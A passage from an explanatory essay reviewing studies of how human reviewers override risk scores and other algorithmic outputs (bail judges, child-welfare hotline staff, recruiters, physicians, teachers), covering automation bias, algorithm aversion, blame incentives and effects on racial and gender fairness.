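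The selective labels problem arises here too but, as in New York, the researchers could use the differences between judges. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their defendants' behaviour was close to what would be expected if everyone below that score were released. The researchers estimated the remaining difference by extending the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for many scores to obtain the algorithm's expected results at each judge's release rate.

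An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The margin of error for that figure runs from about 41% to 97%, but other results point the same way. Of the people judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released. If that estimate is right, the people judges kept in jail were on average less risky than the people they released.

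The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm hardly changed when the researchers weighted each kind of incident by its cost to society, so the result doesn't seem to depend on treating violent crime and missed appointments as equally serious. A more sophisticated machine-learning algorithm outperformed 95% of the judges.

The way this court worked may help explain why the judges did so badly. They generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link, and the judge typically asked no questions. This gave judges few chances to discover unusual facts about a defendant that the algorithm had not taken into account.

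### The one judge in ten who did better

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm, and luck does not seem to explain it. A judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half fairly well, with a correlation of .64 after adjusting for statistical noise. But the estimates for individual judges were too rough to identify reliably who belonged to the 10%. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared judges who probably did worse than the algorithm with judges who were more likely to beat it.

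Years of experience did not distinguish the better judges from the others, and neither did gender, race, political party, a law degree or time as a prosecutor. The better judges did not override the algorithm less often than the others, and they used the facts in its formula in nearly the same way. The only characteristic that clearly mattered was a past career in law enforcement. Judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

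The groups differed in how they used facts that the algorithm left out. The weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted risk well. They were easier on defendants for whom court staff had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, although such factors did predict trouble. In a survey, the weaker judges gave much more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail.

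The stronger judges also used this information when setting the terms of release. They were about ten percentage points less likely than the weaker judges to demand money, and they more often imposed conditions that addressed the defendant's problems, such as drug treatment or supervision. Part of their advantage may therefore come from making released defendants less risky rather than from predicting who was risky. The study cannot fully separate these explanations.

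The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the case in front of them. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had just handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, usually someone they had not released themselves. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate did not noticeably change.

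The findings suggest that training could help, for instance by telling judges that an out-of-state address is a poor predictor of risk. But the study did not test such training, and a judge who learns which factors her better colleagues consider may still not weigh them as well as they do.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Unlike bail judges, sentencing judges may also consider how much the offender is to blame, what the victim suffered and what will deter others. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines what happened when Virginia gave judges risk scores to use when sentencing felonies, the more serious class of crime.

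The state expected the scores to reduce the number of people in prison. In a summary of the study for a talk at HDSI (2021), a data science initiative at Harvard, Stevenson describes explicit instructions to that effect. Judges responded to the scores by giving shorter sentences to defendants with low scores and longer ones to defendants with high scores, so there was no net fall in imprisonment. The researchers also detected no gain in public safety. In the 2019 version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac report that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

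Judges can use a risk score to decide whom to release, but also whom not to release. The designers of Virginia's score had planned only for the first use.

Judges also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, and Stevenson and Doleac take this as a sign that the judges had other objectives. For example, a judge might give a 19-year-old a shorter sentence because she considers him less to blame, even though young people reoffend more often. This is a bad override if the only aim is to prevent crime, but it may be a good one if she is right that youth reduces blame. Data on reoffending cannot settle whether it is. Angelova and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to measure how judges' discretion affects accuracy in sentencing. An organisation that wants to evaluate overrides therefore has to state first what its staff may legitimately consider.

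### When the hotline's scores were wrong

The strongest field evidence in favour of human review comes from a software fault. Staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that uses records from several public services to predict whether a child will be placed outside the home or be reported again. The staff see a single score from 1 to 20. When the predicted risk of placement is 18 or more, they need a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

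The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros in place of correct values, so some scores were wrong. Most were still close to the correct score. No ethics board would let researchers show hotline staff false scores on purpose, so the fault offered a rare chance to see how staff would respond to them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores for calls up to December 2017 and compared them with the ones staff had seen. If staff had simply followed the tool, two families with the same displayed score would have been equally likely to face an investigation, whatever their correct scores were.

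They were not equally likely, at least when the displayed score was too low. The table covers calls with displayed scores between 11 and 15.

| | Staff ordered an investigation | Investigated cases that received services |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed score was too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Displayed score was correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

The last column is a check that doesn't depend on the model, because a social worker decided whether to offer services after visiting the family. Those visits usually confirmed that the cases with wrongly low scores were serious. Among families whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, staff investigated about the same share however low the displayed score was, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

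The staff had taken the tool into account. Before they had it, they investigated 58% of the families it would have placed in the mandatory group, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%, so they had mainly changed which families they chose. The share of investigations that led to new services rose from 18% to 21%.

### What the hotline staff could see

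The hotline staff could correct the scores because they had two sources of information that the fault did not affect. They heard the caller describe what was happening in the home, which the model did not use. They could also look up the family's records in the county's data system, which showed the correct history even if the model received a zero for the family's past contact with child-welfare services.

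They also knew how to use those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that all of them had decided cases before the county introduced a score. People who join later may not develop the same skill. The tool displayed a number with no explanation, and it is hard to say whether one would have helped. A list of the facts behind the score might have revealed the zeros, but busy staff might also have decided that, with the list, they didn't need to look at the original records.

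The staff were less successful when the displayed score was too high. They investigated 66% of all families that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They were right to investigate the second group less often, but the difference is small. Some of those families may have needed an investigation anyway, since a correct score of 17 is still high. Needing a supervisor's approval may also have discouraged overrides, and closing a case on a child who is later hurt is probably the error that hotline staff fear most. Judges in Maryland showed a different pattern when human errors led to wrong sentencing recommendations. According to a study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, the judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high but to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

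The comparison may also be flawed, because some differences between the two scores came from changes to the records as a case developed, rather than from the fault. If an investigation uncovers new facts about a family and these raise the recalculated score, staff will appear to have spotted a risk that the tool had missed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores much less than the zeros did.

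The hotline study and the bail study can both be right, because they measure overrides against different things. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared a faulty tool with a correctly working version of it, and found that the staff undid much of the damage. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with a tool that was working properly. The hotline result shows that experienced people with their own view of the facts can protect an organisation from a failure nobody has noticed yet, but it does not show that they would improve on correct scores. The bail study contains no such failure, so it could not measure this kind of protection.

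### Few field studies of language models

These tools were points systems, statistical forecasts and models built on administrative records, not language models. The bail study appeared in a journal in 2025, but the most recent decisions in its data date from March 2020. Field studies that measure whether staff are right to overrule a language model are still scarce in 2025 and 2026. The Philippine hiring experiment doesn't measure overrides, because its voice agent only conducted interviews.

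There are reasons to expect different results from a language model that could read a transcript of the hotline call. Its scores should be more accurate because they would draw on the caller's words, which only the staff had before, and the staff should have fewer good reasons to change them. But if the transcript left out a sentence, or the model misread it, only the staff would have heard the original. They would lose that advantage if the organisation also let software answer the phone.

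A firm that already uses a language model could copy the car-parts experiment fairly easily. It would record each override, let a random half take effect where this is safe and lawful, and compare the results.

### When overrides beat the algorithm

In two of these studies, some overrides clearly improved on a tool that was working as intended. Merchants improved on it for growing products, and about a tenth of the bail judges did better than the algorithm across their cases as a whole. The hotline staff improved on a tool with a fault. The most likely reason in all three settings is that staff had information the tool lacked, but such information did not always lead to better decisions. Hoffman and colleagues' recruiters had interviewed people whom the algorithm assessed only from a questionnaire, and those who relied most on their own view still made worse hires. The weaker judges also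 used facts that the algorithm lacked, but those facts predicted little.

The extra fact seems to help mainly when it bears directly on the outcome. A caller's description of an injured child does, as does a record that the software has read as zero, but an impression from an interview may not. Such facts are also more valuable where the algorithm is weak, as it is with a new product or a broken data feed.

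The evidence on feedback is thinner, because none of these studies gave feedback to some staff and withheld it from others. Bail judges got little feedback. When a defendant they had released was arrested again, the new case usually went to another judge, and they could never learn whether someone they had jailed would have come back to court. This may be one reason experience did not make them better. Demand planners, however, raised forecasts too readily even though actual sales soon reveal every mistake in their field. Feedback may do little to correct this when a planner's colleagues welcome optimistic forecasts.

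Stronger incentives did not reliably help either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that bail judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants shortly before the vote, then soon returned to their old habits. The rate of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed. Voters punish a judge far more for one notorious release than for many needless detentions, so an election gives her a reason to be cautious. To improve overrides, an incentive would have to reward her for being right about both the people she releases and the people she jails, but courts seldom learn enough about the people she jails to tell whether she was right.

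## Why do reviewers accept wrong outputs and reject right ones?

Suppose the recruiter in the hiring example has to confirm every result before it takes effect. The software gives one applicant 41 points out of 100 and recommends rejection. It has misread a date on his CV and credited him with two years of experience instead of seven. The recruiter sees the score, decides whether to open the CV, weighs the score against her own opinion, and then confirms or changes the result. She could let the mistake through at any of these points. She could also overrule a correct score for another applicant.

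Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong. A recruiter who confirms the rejection because she cannot open the CV is therefore not showing automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, says the clearest experimental estimate of this bias comes from Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

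The radiologists could see the evidence for themselves, so these results fit the definition of automation bias. But people also follow bad advice from other people. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice that was sometimes inaccurate. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the diagnoses worse under either label. Some of what looks like automation bias may be people's readiness to take advice from any source that seems competent.

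### Seeing the score first

When people see a number before making an estimate, their estimate tends to move towards that number. Psychologists call this anchoring. If the recruiter sees "41" before she opens the CV, she may read it as the CV of a weak applicant.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024) describes what may be a case of reviewers accepting wrong outputs. Prison staff in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to assess whether inmates will reoffend. They see the system's assessment and press one button to confirm it or another to modify it, without recording their own judgement. They agree with the system 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its predictions that someone will reoffend are right.

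Staff could agree with the system this often without being anchored, if most inmates get a low risk rating and the rating is usually right. The paper's two experiments therefore simulated a similar process and varied whether participants saw the system's output before or after making their own judgement. Wrong outputs reduced accuracy, particularly when participants saw them first.

### Is it worth opening the CV?

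The recruiter may also confirm the score without looking further. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that this becomes more tempting as the software improves. In the paper's simple model, a recruiter gains one unit for a correct decision and nothing for a wrong one. She can study the application, which guarantees the right answer but reduces her gain by *C*, or rely on the software with no reduction. She studies the application only if the software's chance of being wrong is greater than *C*.

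Let *C* be 0.2. If the software has a 25% chance of being wrong about an applicant, the recruiter studies the application and gets it right. If better software has a 15% chance of being wrong, she accepts its output and is right 85% of the time. The better software leads to worse decisions, although she acted sensibly given the effort required to check. In the full model, joint accuracy is perfect when the software is useless, because she checks everything, and when the software never errs, but it is lower in between.

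Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview. He paid them their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They had to judge applicants only on mathematical ability. He could score their decisions because he had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' maths. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without a tool or with an algorithm that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. The recruiters knew how accurate their tool was, and had 12 practice applications with feedback before the 32 that counted.

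The table adds the estimated effect of each tool to the average for recruiters without one.

| Tool | Correct decisions | Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Always right | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

This experiment is weak evidence that a better algorithm can make recruiters worse, though people often cite it as proof. The one-point difference in correct decisions between the two imperfect tools could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). The difference is borderline significant on the measure that gives recruiters more credit for being confident when they are right (p = 0.05 or 0.06).

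The difference in time is much clearer, but recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no tool. The weaker tool therefore seems to have slowed people down, rather than the better one making them less attentive. Recruiters with the weaker tool also didn't clearly open more sections of each application, so it is hard to say what they did with the extra ten seconds.

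Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same figures. Recruiters given an algorithm with 85% accuracy were 74% accurate, so he would remove them from simple prediction tasks like this one. He also notes that one tool was described as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes, and the other as performing "well" with "some". This wording might have affected the recruiters more than the percentages did. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic that the difference in time would.

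The model's assumption that effort guarantees the right answer also doesn't fit this task. Recruiters without a tool were right only 72% of the time, so studying an application more closely could not have helped them much. The argument is more convincing for the misread date, which anyone who opened the CV would probably notice.

### When her opinion and the output disagree

If the recruiter does open the CV and sees seven years of experience, she has to decide whether to believe the CV or the software. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) studied this kind of decision in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by giving teachers all the evidence they needed.

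In one experiment, 1,339 teachers in Greece each saw a student's exercise and a list marking each of its five answers right or wrong. The exercise came with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, randomly attributed to a colleague or to an AI. Some teachers saw four right answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggested grade was too harsh. Others saw one right answer, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggested grade was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grade.

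| Suggested grade | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label increased the distance by about 0.3 points, or 22%, when the grade was too harsh, but made no significant difference when it was too lenient. Teachers therefore didn't defer to the AI in general, and people who worry about automation bias should ask which kind of error the reviewer is likely to accept.

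The label had a fairly small effect compared with how far the teachers' grades were from the fair grade. Teachers could find the fair grade by counting the right answers, yet even with a colleague's grade, they were still off by well over a point. Anchoring on the suggested 5 may explain much of this error, but no group graded the exercise without a suggestion, so the study can't show how much.

It is also unclear why the AI's harshness was persuasive. Goulas and colleagues asked teachers what they thought of the grader, and their analysis suggests that perceived ability and responsibility account for much of the effect. But teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both situations. The gap was smaller when the grade was harsh, which the researchers take as a sign that strictness looks like competence. Teachers answered these questions after giving their grade, so they may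 partly have been justifying it. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but the differences between groups are too uncertain to say that such people make worse reviewers.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians notice when an AI stops working. The 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The instructions said the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the sound came from a different recording than the audio, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

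The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every output in the last block was wrong, so they accepted 42% of them. Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

Half of the physicians had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's output, and could then change their answer. This did not improve accuracy overall, though Schlicker and colleagues had expected it to help by preventing the output from acting as an anchor. In the last block, these physicians were right only 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the output first. Their initial classifications did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so they were abandoning correct answers. Their confidence in those initial classifications fell faster than their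 trust in the AI.

Their behaviour is less strange if they believed what they had been told about the AI. Suppose a physician is right about 80% of recordings, the AI is right about 96%, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 recordings, the AI alone will be right 192 times and the physician alone 32 times, so when they disagree, she should expect the AI to be right 86% of the time. Her mistake is to keep using the 96% figure after it has stopped being true. Without feedback, the only sign that the AI has become less accurate is that they disagree more often, which she could also take to mean that she is getting worse. Judging first may have made this more discouraging, because she had put on record each answer she then gave up.

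This explanation is speculative, and the result for the last block comes from just 24 people per group and ten recordings. Still, the trial shows that judging first doesn't reliably protect a reviewer who thinks the system is much better than she is. Judging first may work better for people who have good reason to trust their own judgement.

Reviewers' opinions of a system are also a poor guide to whether they are using it well. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants who accepted more of an AI's biased advice tended to find its suggestions more helpful (correlation .43).

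Language models can mislead reviewers while helping them overall. *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* (2026) tested physicians who classified fatty deposits in neck arteries from written reports. With help from the language model DeepSeek-R1, junior physicians made their most common error 21 times instead of 88. But in 33 of 800 readings, they were right without the model and wrong with it. These errors typically occurred when the report was ambiguous or the case was near the boundary between two categories, so the physicians had less evidence for rejecting the model's answer.

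### Rejecting good advice

In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the recruiters whose tool was always right knew that its recommendations had been correct more than 99% of the time. They still overrode about 15% of them, and were wrong every time. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* attributes such interventions to people's need to contribute. A recruiter who confirms 44 recommendations in a row may feel that she hasn't done her job.

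Another possible reason is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice when one would accept the same advice from a person. *Algorithm Aversion*, a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, is the best-known demonstration. Participants who had seen an algorithm make forecasts and err were less willing to rely on it than participants who had not. Even those who had seen it outperform a human forecaster were less willing. Participants lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

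Most people who use an imperfect algorithm and learn the results will soon see it make a mistake. If it is wrong in 10% of cases, the chance of at least one error in the first ten is 65%. One error is little evidence about whether the algorithm is better than the alternative, but it shows that the algorithm isn't perfect, as some people may have expected it to be.

In a 2018 paper, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Participants also made more accurate forecasts, because fewer of them relied on their own, worse forecasts instead of the algorithm's.

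Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in 2019. They found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person, and called this "algorithm appreciation". In one of their experiments, 88% of participants chose an algorithm's estimate over another person's.

The two findings are compatible because the experiments put people in different situations. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion after people had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Without that experience, their participants were indifferent to the algorithm or preferred it, much like Logg's. People also tend to give their own judgement more weight than anybody's advice, so someone who prefers her own forecast to an algorithm's may be overconfident without being averse to algorithms. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened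 when the alternative was the participant's own estimate, and among people with forecasting expertise.

An experienced reviewer often has her own opinion, professional expertise and memories of the software's mistakes, all of which make her more likely to reject its outputs. If she rarely finds out whether an output was right, she may remember few mistakes, and the software's reputation for accuracy could lead her to accept too many outputs.

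Experts can also reject a correct output because their own evidence seems to contradict it. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026), five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasound scans, half of them from patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve. An AI rated severe disease as highly probable in every severe case. The cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6% of severe cases without the AI and only slightly fewer with it. Most of their errors were in patients with severe disease but a low pressure difference across the valve, and these errors persisted despite the AI's prompts. A low pressure difference usually suggests milder disease, so the cardiologists may have thought they had a good reason to disagree.

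### The power to make changes

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested how letting people adjust an algorithm's output affects accuracy, using the same forecasting task as the 2018 study. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how 20 American high-school students had ranked in a maths test. They worked from a short profile of each student, with facts such as family background and favourite subject.

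Participants chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the estimate unchanged, while others could adjust it. Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they could not adjust the estimate and 73% of the time when they could.

The participants' adjustments made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 17.4 percentile points without adjustments and 18.0 with them, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Participants were also slightly less likely to adjust the least accurate quarter of the estimates (60%) than the others (64%), and they changed the least accurate ones by less.

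The participants probably had no way to notice large errors, because they saw the same facts as the model. An estimate is far off when a student does much better or worse than others with similar profiles, and the profile doesn't show which students will do so. The experiment is therefore a good test of adjustments by people who have no information the model lacks, but it is weak evidence about adjustments by a teacher who knows the student.

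Sele and Chugunova's result is also consistent with the 2018 finding that adjustments improve accuracy, because the two studies compared adjustment with different alternatives. In the 2018 experiments, many people who couldn't adjust the algorithm's forecast used their own, less accurate forecast instead. People in Zurich who couldn't adjust the estimate had to submit it unchanged, which was more accurate than adjusting it. Letting staff make adjustments is worth some loss of accuracy if they would otherwise ignore the algorithm, but it is harder to justify on grounds of accuracy if the organisation can apply the output directly.

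### The same mistakes without any bias

A reviewer with no bias towards or against algorithms could still make all of these mistakes because errors are rare, time is short or the reviewer fears blame.

When errors are rare, most of a reviewer's doubts may be about correct outputs. Suppose the software is wrong in ten of 1,000 cases, and she doubts 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones. She then doubts eight wrong outputs and 99 right ones. Only 7% of her doubts are justified, so by the break-even condition she would do more harm than good by acting on all of them. Accepting an output she doubts is therefore usually sensible. If she accepts them all, an auditor who looks only at the ten errors will see that she accepted eight despite her doubts, and might conclude that she has automation bias.

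The recruiter could investigate her doubts instead of choosing between the output and her first impression, but this takes time. If she has one working day of seven and a half hours to confirm 930 rejections, and needs five minutes to read an application properly, she can read at most 90 and has to confirm the other 840 unread. Even if she judges every application she reads correctly, she will miss about 90% of the wrongful rejections unless the screen shows her which ones to open.

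Blame can push a reviewer in either direction. Let *p* be the probability she assigns to the output being wrong, *A* the blame she expects for accepting a wrong output, and *R* the blame she expects for rejecting a right one. She minimises the blame she can expect by overriding the output only if

p > R ÷ (A + R)

A reviewer who expects equal blame for accepting a wrong output and for rejecting a right one will override whenever she thinks the output is more likely wrong than right. But if she accepts a wrong output, she can say that she followed the system, whereas if she rejects a right one, she can only point to her own judgement. If she expects three times as much blame for a wrong override as for a wrong acceptance, she needs to be more than 75% sure that an output is wrong before she overrides it, so she will accept one that she thinks is 70% likely to be wrong. The Greek teachers may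 have behaved similarly, since those who saw the AI as more responsible for its grade tended to correct less of its harshness.

The threshold for overriding a recommendation can also be too low. If a judge expects three times as much blame for releasing someone who commits a crime as for jailing someone who would not have, she will override a recommendation to release whenever she thinks it has more than a 25% chance of being wrong. Most of the recommendations she rejects near that threshold will be right.

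Telling such a reviewer about automation bias would not give her more time or change whom her employer blames. But lack of time and fear of blame can't explain all of these mistakes. The physicians in the heart-sound trial could replay each recording as often as they liked, and no patient depended on their answers, yet they accepted 42% of the outputs from an AI that was always wrong.

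## Does human review make decisions fairer?

Organisations often keep a human reviewer, hoping they will stop an algorithm from discriminating. Discrimination is harder to catch than a misread date on a CV because it usually shows only as a pattern across many cases. If software rejects one well-qualified woman, she may have had strong competition. Doctors who reviewed patients one at a time corrected only a small part of the bias in the health-care algorithm that predicted cost.

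As with accuracy, whether human review makes decisions fairer depends on the comparison. A person and an algorithm together can be fairer than the person alone but less fair than the algorithm alone, and few studies make both comparisons. Studies also measure different disparities, such as the gap between groups with identical scores or the rate at which recruiters contact women compared with men.

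### How equal scores become unequal decisions

A neutral score can lead to unequal decisions if reviewers override it in different directions for different groups. Suppose a court has two groups of 100 defendants with the same distribution of scores. The algorithm recommends release for 50 people in each group and jail for the other 50. Judges override 20 recommendations in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
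|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommends release | 50 | 50 |
| Judges jail them anyway | 5 (10%) | 15 (30%) |
| Algorithm recommends jail | 50 | 50 |
| Judges release them anyway | 15 (30%) | 5 (10%) |
| **Released in the end** | **60** | **40** |

Let *r* be the number of people the algorithm would release and *d* the number it would jail. If judges jail a share *s* of the first group and release a share *m* of the second, then

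number released = r(1 − s) + dm

Here *r* and *d* are 50 for both groups, so the gap comes entirely from *s* and *m*. The extra jailings in group B account for 10 of the 20 people in the gap, and the extra releases in group A for the other 10.

An auditor could easily miss this because the algorithm treats the groups identically, the judges override 20% of its recommendations in each group, and half of all defendants go free, the same share the algorithm recommended. She would have to count the overrides separately by group and by direction (towards release or detention). Even then, she could not tell from the counts alone whether the judges were biased or had learned something relevant about the people in group B.

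### Race and risk scores

Ben Green and Yiling Chen found a similar pattern in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). Online participants read short descriptions of real defendants, including their race, and predicted how likely each was to miss court or be arrested again before trial. Some participants also saw a risk score, and the study compared their predictions with those of participants who did not. Participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. The score also raised their predictions more for Black defendants than for white ones.

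Two people with the same score could therefore receive different assessments. But the participants who made the assessments were members of the public, and their answers did not affect whether anyone went to jail. Green later drew on such findings to criticise laws that rely on human oversight.

Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared real bail decisions by judges who had a risk prediction with decisions by judges who also had an explicit recommendation (*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, 2024). Albright measured disparity as the gap between how often Black and white defendants with identical scores received lenient bail, meaning that the judge did not require money for release.

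Kentucky's algorithm adds up points for facts about the defendant. According to the Minneapolis Fed, scores of 0 to 5 count as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges could already see the predictions before June 2011. From then on, the state also recommended that they not set money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no such recommendation for high-risk defendants, so Albright could use their cases to estimate what would have happened to the others without the recommendation.

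Lenient decisions for the low-risk and moderate-risk groups rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, a relative increase of about half. Some of this increase may have come from judges who had ignored the predictions until the new law made them look at them. After allowing for that, Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

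White defendants benefited more than Black defendants with the same scores, so the gap between them grew, mainly because judges with more Black defendants in their caseload were less likely to respond to the recommendation. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame if a released defendant committed a crime, but that judges in more racially mixed places felt less protected. The pattern fits this explanation but does not prove what the judges were thinking. The racial result comes from the 2024 version of the paper, and the introduction to the 2025 version reports only the overall effect.

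Such a gap can arise even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Suppose the algorithm recommends leniency for 100 white and 100 Black defendants. One judge hears the cases of 80 white and 20 Black defendants and follows the recommendation 80% of the time, regardless of race. Another hears the cases of 20 white and 80 Black defendants and follows it 40% of the time, also regardless of race. In total, 72 white and 48 Black defendants get lenient bail. To close this gap, the court system would have to make the two judges' practices more alike. Training each judge to ignore race would not help, because each already treats both groups the same.

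Kentucky's judges could overrule the algorithm's recommendations, and often did. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, which means overruling the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. The Intercept (2020) reported a 2019 finding that judges overrode moderate scores to set cash bail more often for Black defendants. Defendants with the same score therefore received the same recommendation but were not all treated the same. These figures cannot show whether the judges would have been fairer without any algorithm, since they had one throughout.

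### Advice that fits a stereotype

A reviewer who accepts every output passes on the algorithm's bias unchanged. Reviewers can also add their own bias through what researchers call selective adherence, which means accepting an output more readily when it fits a stereotype about the affected person's group.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three Dutch experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants each. They compared how participants responded to the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert, and tested whether participants followed the advice more often when it matched an ethnic stereotype. They did not measure how fair the algorithm would have been by itself.

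None of the experiments found automation bias. The first did not test selective adherence. In the second, participants from the general public followed advice more readily when it fitted the stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the human expert. The problem therefore seems to lie in how people take advice in general, and replacing the algorithm with a human adviser would not have removed it.

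The third experiment, with civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, many of them from migrant backgrounds. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot rule out that the result came from other differences between civil servants and the general public, such as training and experience. The experiments therefore do not show that officials follow stereotyped advice.

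### A fair algorithm and a discriminatory one

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested what happens when reviewers know that an algorithm discriminates. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) compared professionals who decided alone with those who had a "fair" algorithm and those who had one that could discriminate. They measured how much an applicant's gender and nationality affected their chance of being chosen, after accounting for their other characteristics.

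The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. They added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes, and played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay. The researchers then trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, to predict who would do well. The fair version left out gender and nationality, while the discriminatory version used both and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly.

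In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Those with an algorithm saw its overall grade for each applicant and its grade for each characteristic. With the discriminatory version, a man might have two plus signs beside his gender and a woman two minus signs. The researchers had told these participants that relying on the algorithm might lead them to discriminate.

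Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair algorithm, the preference for women disappeared, but German participants remained biased against Italians. With the discriminatory algorithm, choices shifted towards men and further against Italians. Accounts differ on how large the shift towards men was. The conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the preference for women turned into discrimination against them. A detailed section of the 2025 report describes only a weaker preference for women overall, with a reversal among male professionals.

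The participating professionals were no more likely to follow the fair algorithm than the discriminatory one. Even when either algorithm's recommendation was strongest, they followed it only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored it. The algorithms therefore had little influence on the professionals, but enough to change which groups they favoured.

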